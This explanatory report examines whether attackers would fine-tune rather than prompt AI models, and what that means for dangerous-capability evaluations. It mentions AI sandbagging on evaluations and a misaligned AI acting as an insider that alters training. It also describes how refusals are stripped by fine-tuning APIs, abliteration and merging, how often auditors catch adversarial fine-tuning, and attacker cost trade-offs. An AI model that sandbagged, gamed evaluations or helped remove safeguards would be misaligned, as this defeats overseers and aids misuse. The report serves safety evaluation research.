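# Fine-tuning as the likelier route to harmful AI behaviour, and what it means for safety evaluations

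## Prompting, fine-tuning and what a capability evaluation claims

Fine-tuning means training a finished AI model further on a smaller set of examples or tasks. It changes the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Prompting changes only the model's input text, not its weights.

Developers, government institutes and outside researchers run safety evaluations to learn whether a model could help someone build a weapon, attack computer networks or do other serious harm. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) observed in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* that most of these evaluations work by prompting. A common criticism is that people set on serious harm would change the model's weights instead. A misaligned AI system, one that acts against its developer's intent, might do the same if it had access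 to training. If the criticism is right, evaluations that only prompt the model understate the danger.

### How training shapes a model

A language model is a neural network, made up of layers of simple processing units with a weight on each connection between them. Training runs examples through the network and adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes two main stages. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model with broad knowledge. Post-training needs far less computing power and turns the base model into a working assistant. Fine-tuning by a customer, an attacker or an evaluator uses the same methods as post-training and starts where the developer stopped.

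Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate example answers. For each example, the training software measures how probable the model makes the given answer, then adjusts the weights slightly to make it more probable. SFT requires someone to supply the answers, whereas reinforcement learning (RL) requires only a way to score the model's own. OpenAI's customer guide, *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, describes a loop in which the model produces several responses to each prompt, a grader gives each response a number, and the software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring kinds of response more likely. RL therefore suits tasks whose results people can check but could not easily produce themselves, though the model learns little if it never succeeds.

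Fine-tuning need not touch every weight. A model stores its weights in large tables of numbers, or matrices. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes an original matrix $W$ and trains a correction built from two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, so that the model runs with

$$W' = W + BA.$$

If $W$ has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it holds a million numbers. If $B$ is 1,000 by 4 and $A$ is 4 by 1,000, training adjusts only 8,000 numbers. The correction cannot represent every change that full fine-tuning could make, but it needs much less memory. *TamperBench* (2026), a benchmark of tamper resistance (how well a safeguard survives changes to the model), lists LoRA among the methods that make such changes accessible.

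Developers also use fine-tuning to train a model to refuse harmful requests. Refusal training changes how the model responds, but much of the underlying knowledge usually stays in the weights. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) write in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper, that removing a dangerous capability entirely would be ideal but has so far remained technically elusive. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer a request it was trained to refuse. Bengio and colleagues report that jailbreaks have become harder to find, though users still sometimes succeed by rewording a request or splitting it into smaller steps. Evaluators can avoid the need for jailbreaks by testing a helpful-only model, a version that never had refusal training or has had it removed.

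### Five kinds of access

A threat model describes who the adversary is, what access and resources they have, and what they want. Access matters most when choosing between prompting and fine-tuning.

If an adversary can only write prompts, like an ordinary chatbot user, the developer can screen the prompts and the model's outputs, keep records and close the user's account.

A fine-tuning API lets customers fine-tune a company's model without receiving its weights. The customer supplies the examples or the scoring rule, and the company runs the training on its own machines, where it can inspect the data and refuse the job. OpenAI restricted self-serve fine-tuning on May 7, 2026. Existing active customers can start new jobs until January 6, 2027, according to a company notice reproduced in *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability*, and the models they have already tuned will run until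 OpenAI retires the base model. Other companies are expanding access. Thinking Machines Lab's *One Year of Tinker* (2026) presents its service as a way for anyone to use the full range of fine-tuning methods with a few lines of code, and Together AI's *Together Post-Training* offers SFT and RL on open models such as Qwen, GLM and Kimi. Customers of these services don't need their own chips or a team to run them.

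Anyone, including an adversary, can download an open-weight model, modify it and run it without the filters the developer had placed around it. The developer cannot recall the downloaded copies. Bengio and colleagues estimated that the best closed models were less than a year ahead of the best open-weight ones on prominent benchmarks, so adversaries have this access to models fairly close to the frontier.

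Someone who steals the weights of a model that the developer meant to keep private is in the same technical position. Shah and colleagues treat theft as a separate problem and address it with security measures, such as limiting how many people can access the weights without anyone else's approval.

The remaining kind is a position inside the developer's training process. An employee, an intruder or an AI system working there could alter the training data, the scoring or the code, and so shape the weights before anyone outside sees the model. Shah and colleagues borrow a category from computer security and plan for the AI system as an untrusted insider.

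Only the adversary with prompts alone has no way to change the weights. Che and colleagues use the name "model tampering" for attacks that change either the weights or the internal activations, the intermediate values that a model computes on its way to an answer. They argue that evaluators need such attacks to assess models that are open, leaked or tunable through an API. (The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "tampering" more narrowly, for secret interference with a system's development.)

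### Could it, and would it?

Hubinger (2023), in *When can we trust model evaluations?*, distinguishes capability evaluations, which test whether a model could do a task if it were trying to, from alignment evaluations, which test under what circumstances it would actually try. For example, a capability evaluation might test whether a model can copy itself to other computers and keep running there, while an alignment evaluation might test whether it would ever try to talk people out of shutting it down.

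The essay sketches a rule for training larger models that combines capability and alignment evaluations. If capability evaluations indicate that the next model could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried, the developer may go ahead. If the model might be able to, the developer must show through alignment evaluations that it would not try, or else stop. Hubinger offers this only as an illustration, but it explains why capability evaluations matter so much. As long as they indicate that the model could not cause a catastrophe, the developer does not have to answer the harder question of what it would choose to do.

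Fine-tuning mainly tests capability. If an evaluator trains a model to perform a dangerous task and the model then performs it, the evaluator learns that the model can do the task after such training, but very little about whether the original model would have attempted it. Hubinger also gives a different condition for trusting each kind of test. For instance, a prompt-only result can be trusted only if the model is not gaming the evaluation.

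### From a score to an upper bound

"Could it?" still leaves a developer some way from a decision. Clymer (2025), in *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, an essay published by the AI safety group Redwood Research, gives a more practical definition. A capability evaluation produces a number, and the number is meant to be an upper bound on the score that particular models will reach on some measure of risk in a particular deployment. Write $R$ for the risk score that the models would really reach and $C$ for the evaluator's number. The evaluation then claims that

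$$R \le C.$$

This is a much stronger claim than a report that a model answered 12% of the questions correctly. Clymer divides the work of getting there into four steps:

1. **Risk metric.** The developer specifies what to bound, for example the number of backdoors (hidden ways into a program) that a model inserts into company code each month.
2. **Proxy task.** The developer builds a task that resembles the dangerous one or contains easier parts of it. In Clymer's example, researchers set programming problems in which an untrusted model tries to slip in a backdoor despite monitoring.
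3. **Elicitation.** Testers try to get the model to show the most it can do on the proxy task. They may use prompts, fine-tuning or scaffolding, which is software that gives a model tools and lets it work through a task in stages. In the backdoor study a red team, a group that plays the attacker, prompted models to carry out the most promising attacks.
4. **Extrapolation.** The developer reasons from the proxy result to a bound on the original metric. The backdoor researchers used statistics and game theory to make a cautious estimate for a real deployment.

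The criticism of prompt-only tests concerns elicitation. If testers get less out of the model than an adversary would, careful extrapolation will not correct the upper bound on its capabilities unless the developer has added a margin for that shortfall.

Elicitation has two purposes in Clymer's account, and they call for different arguments even where the techniques are the same. Human-bounding elicitation puts a limit on what a human adversary could achieve by modifying or using the model. The bound holds if the red team standing in for the adversary is at least as capable. In Clymer's example, 100 full-time contractors stand in for lone-wolf terrorists. The contractors are probably more numerous and more skilled, and they can read the same published research. The comparison gets harder as methods improve. A developer that keeps its model on secure servers can repeat the evaluation periodically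 and respond to the results. Once the weights are released, the developer can still repeat the evaluation but can no longer withdraw the model, and Clymer doubts that any red team could stand in for the whole machine-learning research community.

Generalization-bounding elicitation addresses the possibility that the model itself will perform dangerously on real-world inputs in ways the test inputs did not reveal. The model may have been sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on the evaluation. It may also have a leftover aversion to harmful tasks, or a habit of imitating how a person would respond when it could do better by its own methods. Clymer says developers commonly deal with this either by prompting a helpful-only model, which is convenient because the same model can be used for many tests, or by fine-tuning the model on the particular dangerous task.

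### A harmless example: chess

The essay *Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT* (2023) compared two ways of getting an early ChatGPT model, GPT-3.5, to play chess. In ordinary conversation, the model could not produce a legal move by move 8 in one game and by move 14 in another. When a prompt cast it as a grandmaster and supplied the full record of the game before every move, the same model played legally for 20 to 30 moves, at a strength of about 1000 on the Elo rating scale, and checkmated the weakest setting of the chess program Stockfish on move 22. The author guessed that complete game records looked more like the chess in the model's training data.

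Suppose a chess website wants to know how much a cheat could gain from this model. It needs human-bounding elicitation, in which testers try prompts, extra software and fine-tuning with at least the skill and patience of the cheats. Suppose a school also offers the model as a practice partner and promises that it will never play above a beginner's level. Nobody at the school is trying to make the model play better, but a pupil who pastes in a full game record may do so by accident. Testers who had only chatted with the model would have missed this, so the school needs generalization-bounding elicitation.

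### Why a low prompted score is only a lower bound

The chess result has a simple general form. Let $s(W,p)$ be the score of a model with weights $W$ on prompt $p$. Let $P$ be the prompts that the testers tried, and let $\mathcal{W}$ be all the weights that an adversary could reach by fine-tuning, including the original $W$. Then

$$\max_{p \in P} s(W,p) \;\le\; \max_{\text{all } p} s(W,p) \;\le\; \max_{W' \in \mathcal{W},\ \text{all } p} s(W',p).$$

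A prompt-only evaluation measures the quantity on the left. If an adversary can fine-tune the model, the evaluator needs a bound on the quantity on the right. Each inequality holds because adding options to a search cannot make its best result worse, but the prompted score doesn't show how large either gap is. Testers cannot close even the first gap by trying every prompt because, as Che and colleagues point out, there are vastly more possible strings of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) than particles in the known universe. A high prompted score therefore shows that the model can do the test task, but a low one may result from either a weak model or a weak search.

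Greenblatt and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, deliberately built the extreme case by training models to perform poorly on certain tasks unless the prompt contained a password. Testers without the password saw weak performance on those tasks, even though the models could do them well.

Common reporting practices make the problem worse. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) stresses that an average over many attempts does not measure the best a model can do. An automated agent may also fail because of a refusal or a broken website that has nothing to do with the ability being tested. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic evaluations, argues that a capability claim made without describing the elicitation method describes only a testing configuration, and that most of the literature makes such claims.

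However, the lower bound applies only to the test task, not to harm in the world. Bengio and colleagues find that benchmark scores often overstate how useful a system is in practice, because real work is messier than a test. A prompted score can therefore understate what the model can do on the test task and still overstate what anyone could accomplish with it, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel.

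A single round of fine-tuning also doesn't establish the best a model can do. *Fine tuning is not sufficient for capability elicitation* (2024) returned to chess, fine-tuning GPT-3.5 with several prompt formats. Before fine-tuning, illegal-move rates ranged from about 5% to more than 25% across the formats that nearly always produced a recognisable move. Fine-tuning largely removed the differences among prompts that presented the game as one block of text, but models that received the game one message at a time remained clearly worse, despite being trained on the same data. Willison (2024), discussing a blogger's similar experiments with the later model GPT-4o, reported that including three worked examples in the prompt greatly improved performance, and found the results from better prompts more convincing than those from fine-tuning.

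Commenters on the 2024 chess study objected that its title overstated the findings. They said the researchers might have used too little data, OpenAI's service might have applied a very light form of LoRA, and GPT-3.5 had probably seen an unusual amount of chess in one particular notation. One commenter proposed the more modest claim that a serious effort at fine-tuning may bring out a model's abilities more efficiently than an equally serious effort at prompting. That claim is enough to support the case against prompt-only tests if it holds for the tasks and adversaries in question.

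## The argument that a determined attacker would fine-tune

Whether an adversary gains more from fine-tuning than from prompting depends on which models they can reach, what they can spend and how much help they need. The case against prompt-only evaluations makes assumptions about all of these. Written out, it has six premises and two conclusions:

1. The attacker can get access to fine-tune a capable model.
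2. Fine-tuning is cheap compared with the attacker's means.
3. Fine-tuning removes refusals with less loss of answer quality than jailbreaks.
4. Fine-tuning can also add skill at the harmful task.
5. The modified model lasts, and the attacker can run it unmonitored and pass it on.

Therefore a determined attacker fine-tunes.

6. An evaluation should bound what such an attacker can do.

Therefore evaluators must fine-tune too.

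An attacker needs both access and money to fine-tune a model. They might do it to get better answers, to add skills to the model or to gain lasting control over it, and one strong reason may be enough. The conclusion that a determined attacker would fine-tune is a prediction about what a sensible attacker would choose, which may differ from what attackers have done so far.

### Access

Premise 1 is true of open-weight models, but not for an attacker who can only prompt a closed one. To fine-tune a closed model, an attacker needs a fine-tuning API, a stolen copy of the weights or a position inside the company.

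*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that restricting open releases would address only part of the problem, because fine-tuning attacks work on any model that a company lets its customers tune. The paper says this includes most commercial models, though it appeared shortly before OpenAI restricted its fine-tuning service. In *Jailbreak-Tuning*, Murphy, Bowen and colleagues (2025) used commercial services to fine-tune models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic until the models rarely refused anything. Two of the three services screened the training data, but this did not stop the researchers. They point out that even a perfect defence against jailbreaks would not prevent fine-tuning attacks.

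Companies can check more carefully. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) tested an AI auditor that examined the training data and had access to the model before and after fine-tuning. The tests included more than 1,400 audits, covering eight kinds of attack and five harmless models. In its best configuration, the auditor caught 56.2% of the attacks at a false-alarm rate of 1%. If every job had an independent 56.2% chance of detection, an attacker who submitted four would have about a 90% chance of getting at least one through. Real attempts would not be independent, because a company that catches one can close the account and look for similar jobs. Better checks by the company therefore weaken premise 1 for fine-tuning APIs.

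### Cost

The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which developers of the most capable general-purpose models can sign, defines a class of serious non-state attacker as the equivalent of ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. The computing cost of fine-tuning is a tiny fraction of that budget. It averaged $50 per job on the closed models that Murphy and colleagues attacked, and thousands of training steps on an open model cost perhaps tens of dollars, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026).

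Those sums don't cover the people who prepare the data, repair failed runs and judge whether the model has improved, or the hardware needed to run the fine-tuned model. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, say that the largest open-weight models take substantial computing power and expertise to fine-tune and serve, which concentrates this risk among well-resourced actors. Premise 2 can therefore fail for one person with a laptop and a very large model, even though the weights are free.

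*Gradient Immunity* (2026), a paper on defending open models against fine-tuning, notes that an attacker with very large resources could train or repurpose a separate harmful model, so protecting the released one would matter less. The argument that a determined attacker would fine-tune therefore applies best to attackers who have the resources to adapt someone else's model but not to build a comparable one.

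### Answer quality and added skill

Murphy and colleagues base premise 3 on earlier studies in which the jailbreaks that made models more willing to help also tended to make their answers worse. Newer models have weakened this premise. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, found that the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its benchmark performance when jailbroken, while the stronger Opus 4.6 lost only 7.7%. The losses were larger on tasks that needed more reasoning, so fine-tuning may keep an advantage for long, difficult projects, but an attacker who wants facts from a strong model has much less to gain from it.

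But a jailbreak that gives good answers when it works may still rarely work. When Zhu and colleagues tested their 28 jailbreaks against the filters that Anthropic uses to block dangerous biology, most almost never got through, but one automated attack got through at least 92% of the time with little loss of answer quality. Premise 3 needs to separate how good the answers are from how often the attacker gets one.

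People who hold the weights have further options. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) argues that they would probably try simpler methods, which involve no training, before fine-tuning. If all they want is a model that doesn't refuse, they may never need to fine-tune.

The argument therefore depends more on premise 4. If fine-tuning only removed refusals, thoroughly testing a helpful-only model might be enough. Evaluators have a reason to train a model on the dangerous task itself only if attackers could, through fine-tuning, make it better at that task or bring out skill that prompts do not.

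An attacker who wants to add skill has to supply good examples or a reliable way of scoring attempts, and someone without the expertise will often lack both. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs* (2026) reports that training open models on apparently harmless outputs from closed, safeguarded models improved the open models' harmful capabilities. The stronger model supplied the expertise without having to answer a harmful request. Premise 4 is therefore plausible even for attackers who are not experts, provided they have a model they can train. On a fine-tuning API, the premise again depends on whether the company recognises what the training data is for.

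### Copies and the four tiers of attacker

Premise 5 holds for open and stolen weights, because the developer has no control over the copies. It mostly fails for a fine-tuning API, because the company can monitor how customers use the tuned model and can delete it.

People also share jailbreaks, but when the developer of a hosted model fixes a weakness, the jailbreak that used it stops working for everyone at once. Nobody can fix all the copies of a modified model at once when they are on thousands of private machines.

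Tse and colleagues examine who could take advantage of this. Their framework is the joint work of Concordia AI, a social enterprise concerned with AI safety, and Z.AI, the Chinese developer of the open GLM models. It describes at least four tiers of actor:

- **Ordinary users** leave the weights alone and rely on published jailbreaks and other ready-made tools.
- **Skilled developers** have a single multi-chip computer and use public tools for LoRA, other fine-tuning and model editing.
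- **Professional teams** have the engineering capacity to fine-tune all the weights, build agents around the model and optimise the whole system.
- **Well-resourced actors** have expertise, private data, money and computing power comparable to those of a model developer.

Counting the people in each tier would give a misleading picture of the danger, because a model's safeguards have to be removed only once. Tse and colleagues point out that a professional team or a well-resourced actor can strip them and publish the resulting model, which ordinary users can then download and run.

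Some invented numbers show how quickly this adds up. Suppose 500 groups in the world could remove a certain model's safeguards, and each has an independent 1% chance of doing so and publishing the result. The chance that at least one does is

$$1 - 0.99^{500} \approx 99\%.$$

A developer may have to expect a modified copy of its model even if almost nobody with the skill to make one would misuse the model this way. This applies only when people can copy the weights. On a fine-tuning API, each attacker has to get past the company separately, and the company learns from each attempt it catches.

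### When fine-tuning pays

In an early forum discussion of the risks of open weights, one participant asked why anyone would bother to obtain and fine-tune weights if a plausible cover story in a prompt would work. Another replied that cover stories would take a lot of time for some requests, and that future models might detect them. The disagreement is partly about how much effort each method takes, which the following example illustrates with invented figures.

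Each attempt with a prompt costs the attacker 1 dollar and produces a useful answer 5% of the time, which makes 20 dollars per useful answer. Fine-tuning costs 1,000 dollars once. After that, 80% of attempts work, and a useful answer costs 1.25 dollars. Let $F$ be the one-off cost of fine-tuning, $c$ the cost of an attempt, and $q_0$ and $q_1$ the success rates before and after. The two routes cost the same when the number of useful answers reaches

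$$n^* = \frac{F}{c/q_0 - c/q_1} = \frac{1000}{20 - 1.25} \approx 53.$$

Someone who wants a handful of answers should keep prompting. Someone planning a project with hundreds of steps should fine-tune. The result is very sensitive to how well prompting works:

| Prompts that work | Cost per useful answer by prompting | Useful answers before fine-tuning pays |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 dollars | about 1,333 |
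| 5% | 20 dollars | about 53 |
| 1% | 100 dollars | about 10 |

Better defences against prompting therefore push attackers towards fine-tuning, if they have access to it. A developer who makes jailbreaks ten times harder may see fewer of them and conclude that the model is safer, when the most persistent attackers have switched to fine-tuning, which the developer's prompt tests do not cover. Zhu and colleagues describe a milder form of this shift, in which stronger safeguards push attackers towards more complex jailbreaks.

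The defences are still worth having. An attacker who needs 20 useful answers pays 40 dollars when half of all prompts work and 400 dollars when only 5% do. Fine-tuning would cost 1,025 dollars, so prompting is still cheaper, but the defences have made it ten times as expensive. They lose much of this effect once someone has published a modified copy of a comparable model. The next attacker pays nothing for training, so $F$ falls to zero and the modified model is cheaper from the first answer, leaving aside the cost of hardware to run it.

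### Three objections

Evaluations that account for fine-tuning are relevant to more than the few attackers who can train a model. Most people who try to misuse AI have little technical skill, but they can download modified models that others have republished, and some could use commercial fine-tuning services that do much of the engineering. Neither option turns a novice into an expert. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* says that malicious actors differ in their ability to apply elicitation techniques, in the subject knowledge they need to write good prompts and judge the answers, and in their computing resources. A downloaded model with its refusals removed makes up for a lack of skill in elicitation, but its user may still be unable to tell a correct answer from a dangerous mistake, or to carry out the work in a laboratory. An evaluation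 of what unskilled people could do should therefore give them the modified model and test what they can do with the knowledge they already have.

The objection that the strongest models are closed is harder to answer. If an attacker can only prompt the best model and can only fine-tune a weaker one, the weaker one may be the worse choice even after training. In the invented example, suppose the task is so hard that the best model available for fine-tuning would give a useful answer in only 4% of attempts. Each useful answer would then cost 25 dollars, and fine-tuning would never pay for itself. How often this happens depends on the gap between open and closed models, which attackers can narrow by training an open model on harmless-looking outputs from a closed one. The same paper on safeguarded outputs cites research in which adversaries divided a malicious task between a closed and an open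 model and accomplished what neither model could do alone. The objection still largely holds for a closed model with secure weights and no fine-tuning API, because its users can only prompt it.

Running a very large model is also expensive. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, needs a terabyte of memory just to hold the weights, far more than a home computer has. When someone publishes a modified copy, others avoid the cost of training but still have to pay to run it. However, an attacker can rent suitable machines for a limited time, and one group could run the model for many users. The cost is a real barrier to individuals who want to use the largest models alone, but a small one to the professional teams and well-resourced actors who worry evaluators most.

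### What evaluators should do about it

Premise 6 is a claim about what evaluations are for, and people working on them have argued about it for years. *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access...* (Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues, 2023) examined the danger of open weights in biology. In an online discussion of the study, a contributor to later biosafety evaluations wrote that a red team should be able to fine-tune the model and use the resulting model without filters. The developer would not have to hand over the weights, because it could run the training itself with the red team's data and settings, then give the team access to the finished model.

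A commenter on *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, a post by a former OpenAI employee, recalled raising this point in 2022, during the first work on dangerous-capability tests. The commenter had warned colleagues that the tests would be "worse than useless" if fine-tuning never became an important part of them. The colleagues agreed that they would give fine-tuning that role eventually, and used weaker methods in the meantime. Almost three years later, the commenter was sad to see that training for specific tasks was still not the norm.

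*Model evals for dangerous capabilities*, a list of recommended practices, included training on similar tasks only as a "bonus". A forum commenter objected that machine-learning researchers routinely fine-tune a general model to find out the most it can do on a task. The commenter proposed that developers publish two results. One would measure the hazard with the company's protections in place, including any limits on customer fine-tuning. The other would assume the weights had been stolen or released and let the red team work on them without restriction.

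This division shows when premise 6 leads to fine-tuning. Another forum commenter argued that the choice of test depends on what the evaluation is meant to measure. Prompt tests can show whether a model is safe to offer through a closed API without fine-tuning. If customers can fine-tune the model, the red team should try to fine-tune it under the same checks customers face. If the weights might be stolen or published, the red team should work without those restrictions. The commenter also rejected the idea that developers could release the weights and rely on the open-source community to report any dangers. That works for software because maintainers can fix a bug and users can install the update, but nobody can remove a dangerous ability from copies people have already downloaded.

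Evaluators still have a reason to fine-tune a closed model, even though outsiders can only prompt it. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that evaluators must be confident they have not missed abilities that attackers could find. Fine-tuning, or access to a model without safety training, can give evaluators an advantage over attackers who have neither, which helps make up for prompts the evaluators failed to think of. If the weights leak or the developer publishes them, attackers can fine-tune the model too, and the advantage largely disappears.

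The EU code similarly requires its signatories to at least match the elicitation abilities of the misuse actors relevant to the danger they are assessing. It lists fine-tuning only as an example of a suitable technique, so not every test has to include it. But if the relevant actor could fine-tune the model, an evaluator who only writes prompts would struggle to show that they match that actor's abilities.

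Tse and colleagues go further for open-weight models. They recommend that developers assess the most that a well-resourced actor could extract from the weights by fine-tuning, and they call such worst-case tests necessary before release. They also want developers to compare the result with what people can already do using existing tools. If a modified model adds little to those tools, its release may add little risk even when its score is alarming. The second conclusion of the argument therefore needs qualifying. Fine-tuning helps to bound what an attacker could get from the model, but a decision about release also requires an estimate of how much harm the release would add.

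Few developers of open models have reported adversarial fine-tuning tests done before release. As of August 2026, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* identified only one frontier open-weight release, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported such tests.

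## What malicious users have been seen to do

Attackers don't always do what would serve them best, so the prediction that they would fine-tune has to be checked against their behaviour. Goldstein and Sastry (2024), in *The PPOu Framework*, divide the assessment of any suspected misuse of AI into three stages:

1. **Plausibility.** Can the system do the harmful thing at all?
2. **Performance.** How well, how reliably and how cheaply does it do it, compared with the attacker's other tools?
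3. **Observed use.** Do people use it that way in practice?

Researchers have often removed models' refusals by fine-tuning in the laboratory, which establishes plausibility. Performance is harder to establish, because fine-tuning has to be more useful to the attacker than a jailbreak, a modified model published by someone else, or a web search. For observed use, Goldstein and Sastry want investigators to establish what the misuse was, who was responsible and how often it happened.

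Observing malicious users matters because analysts often guess wrong about what their adversaries will do. One cause is mirroring, the assumption that an adversary would misuse a system in the same way the analyst would. According to Goldstein and Sastry, US government analysts in the 1980s feared that public encryption code would help the Soviet Union break into American networks. The threat that emerged came instead from criminals, who used encryption to hide their activities. Machine-learning researchers routinely fine-tune models, so they may likewise overestimate how readily a criminal would do it.

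### Deepfake image models

The clearest evidence that malicious users fine-tune comes from image models. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, a site where people share image models. Nearly all were intended to produce realistic pictures of a particular real person. Users had downloaded these models almost 15 million times since November 2022. The uploaders had labelled 80% of them as LoRA models, so most were made by fine-tuning. When the researchers looked closely at about 2,000 deepfake models from Civitai and a second site, 96% depicted women. Not all the targets were famous, and one had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

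Fine-tuning attracts people who want to make deepfakes because it can teach an image model a face it doesn't know. The model may have learned a film star's face from its original training data, but it has probably never seen a private individual, and a written description would not be precise enough to reproduce her face. Fine-tuning can teach the model her face with a small set of photographs and a consumer-grade computer. By December 2024, 44% of the new LoRA models that Hawkins and colleagues examined for Flux, a popular open image model released that August, were built to produce deepfakes of real people.

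The researchers judged each model by its name, tags and description. They generated no images, for ethical reasons, so they could not establish how many of the models people used for sexual pictures. About 14.5% carried the tag "sexy" and far fewer carried explicit terms, but Civitai's rules give uploaders a reason to be discreet. Downloads are also a poor measure of harm, since one copy can produce thousands of pictures or none. The count of models leaves out those that people share privately.

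*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* reports that modified open image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse.

Abusers can also work without fine-tuning, because some image tools will alter a photograph supplied with the prompt. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026), a study of the technologies behind non-consensual intimate images, cites an NBC News report that Apple threatened to remove the chatbot Grok from its App Store over sexualised deepfakes.

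### Language models that no longer refuse

Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing AI models, holds thousands of language models with their refusals removed. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (Garcia, May, McKenzie and colleagues, 2026), a study from the AI security company 10a Labs, counted 3,471 originals published between January 2024 and early March 2026. It also found 8,164 compressed copies, which are easier to run on consumer hardware. Three accounts had produced 52% of the copies. One of them later disappeared from the site, but copies of its models remained in circulation. Sokhansanj's *Uncensored AI in the Wild* found that the top 5% of providers accounted for over 60% of downloads of such models. These findings are consistent with a few people removing the safeguards and many others using the resulting models.

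People have also removed refusals by methods other than fine-tuning. Abliteration, which is quicker, identifies a pattern of internal activity associated with refusing and suppresses it without any training. Another method merges a model with one that already lacks refusals. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) identified 11,598 uncensored models on Hugging Face, of which about three quarters were compressed copies. Of the rest, 1,620 came from training or fine-tuning, 744 from merging and 548 from abliteration.

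Abliteration has since become much more common. Garcia and colleagues report that an automated tool for it appeared in late 2025 and accounted for 54% of new original uncensored models in the first quarter of 2026. People published about 89 new uncensored models a month before the tool's release and about 338 a month afterwards. There is therefore strong evidence that people strip refusals from open models, but fine-tuning is no longer their main way of doing it.

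Unlike abliteration, fine-tuning can teach a model something new. Lin and colleagues found 637 uncensored models with listed training data, of which 454 were trained on data that included harmful content and 183 on ordinary data with the refusals removed. "Harmful" is a broad category, however. Across the whole collection, 3,446 models advertised sexual role-play and only 413 advertised offensive cybersecurity. Some companies have published series of models tailored to offensive hacking and built commercial web services on them, so at least a few people are trying to add dangerous skills.

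Lin and colleagues measured how often a sample of models answered harmful requests and how harmful the answers were. The fine-tuned models answered 78% of the requests, with an average harm score of 4.43 out of 5, and the abliterated models answered 68%, with an average score of 4.32. These figures show that both methods make models willing to answer harmful requests, but the study did not test whether either method makes them better at hacking.

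Download counts for uncensored models can be a poor measure of demand for modified models. The study by Lin and colleagues calls a model uncensored if it lacks proper safeguards, whether or not anyone removed them. It lists almost 20 million downloads for Mistral 7B as its developer released it, and the five most downloaded models on the list are all developers' own releases.

### What people build with them

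Software gives a better idea of what people want the models for. Garcia and colleagues found 1,643 programs on the code-sharing site GitHub that used or recommended uncensored models. They classified 411 (25%) as explicitly malicious, a category that includes tools for hacking, fraud and writing malware. In an earlier study by Lin and colleagues, two security professionals reviewed 229 programs and judged 14 (about 6%) to be designed for malicious services. All 14 were for sexual role-play or storytelling.

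Malicious software may have become more common between the two studies, but the researchers also used different criteria for what counted as malicious. Garcia and colleagues relied on an AI classifier and did not measure its accuracy. Neither study counted victims, and some of these programs may never have harmed anyone.

According to Garcia and colleagues, the makers of the hacking programs took a model that someone else had already modified and gave it a malicious purpose through prompts, connected tools and the design of the interface. They did not change the weights any further.

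Operators of paid services also combine open and closed models. Lin and colleagues identified 52 web services that ran uncensored models. Most were for sexual role-play, and 10 offered help with hacking or malicious code. About 71% of the 52 also offered closed models or models with their safeguards intact. One role-play service with more than 14,000 active users offered two uncensored open models under new names that concealed their origin, and included GPT-4 in its more expensive subscriptions. The operator sold both kinds because the closed models were more capable but refused more requests.

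### Crime by prompting

Many criminals use large AI companies' models without changing any weights. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity, covering March 2025 to March 2026 and including only accounts for which it had enough detail. Together, the account holders had used AI for all 14 tactics in MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of what attackers do, from reconnaissance to final damage. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, commenting on the findings, gave most weight to evidence that AI was letting low-skilled attackers operate at the level of much more capable ones. If prompting a hosted model already achieves that, fine-tuning would help attackers less.

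Criminals also sell AI to one another. *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (Axios, 2026) reported that underground marketplaces offered jailbroken models, custom models and AI-powered hacking services. A seller's description doesn't establish what is inside the product. Lin and colleagues mention reports that WormGPT, a well-known criminal chatbot, and EscapeGPT, which its seller had advertised as a jailbreak, both ran on GPT-J, an early open model. GPT-J had no refusals to remove, so neither a jailbreak nor fine-tuning would have been necessary. An earlier study of 212 malicious services, which Lin and colleagues cite, found that operators used both jailbreak prompts and uncensored models.

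Uncensored models seem to be a minor subject on underground forums. Lin and colleagues collected 16,106 listings from three forums and found only 32 about such models. Most of the 32 promoted finished products, and in the rest experienced users explained how to build a private alternative from downloaded models. But the researchers searched by model name, so they would have missed listings from sellers who conceal which model their product uses.

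The most recent official evidence comes from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which reported a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* that the attackers used software designed for authorised security testing, in which an AI agent searches for weaknesses and tries to exploit them. They combined it with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". These resellers provide access to a company's hosted model without its permission.

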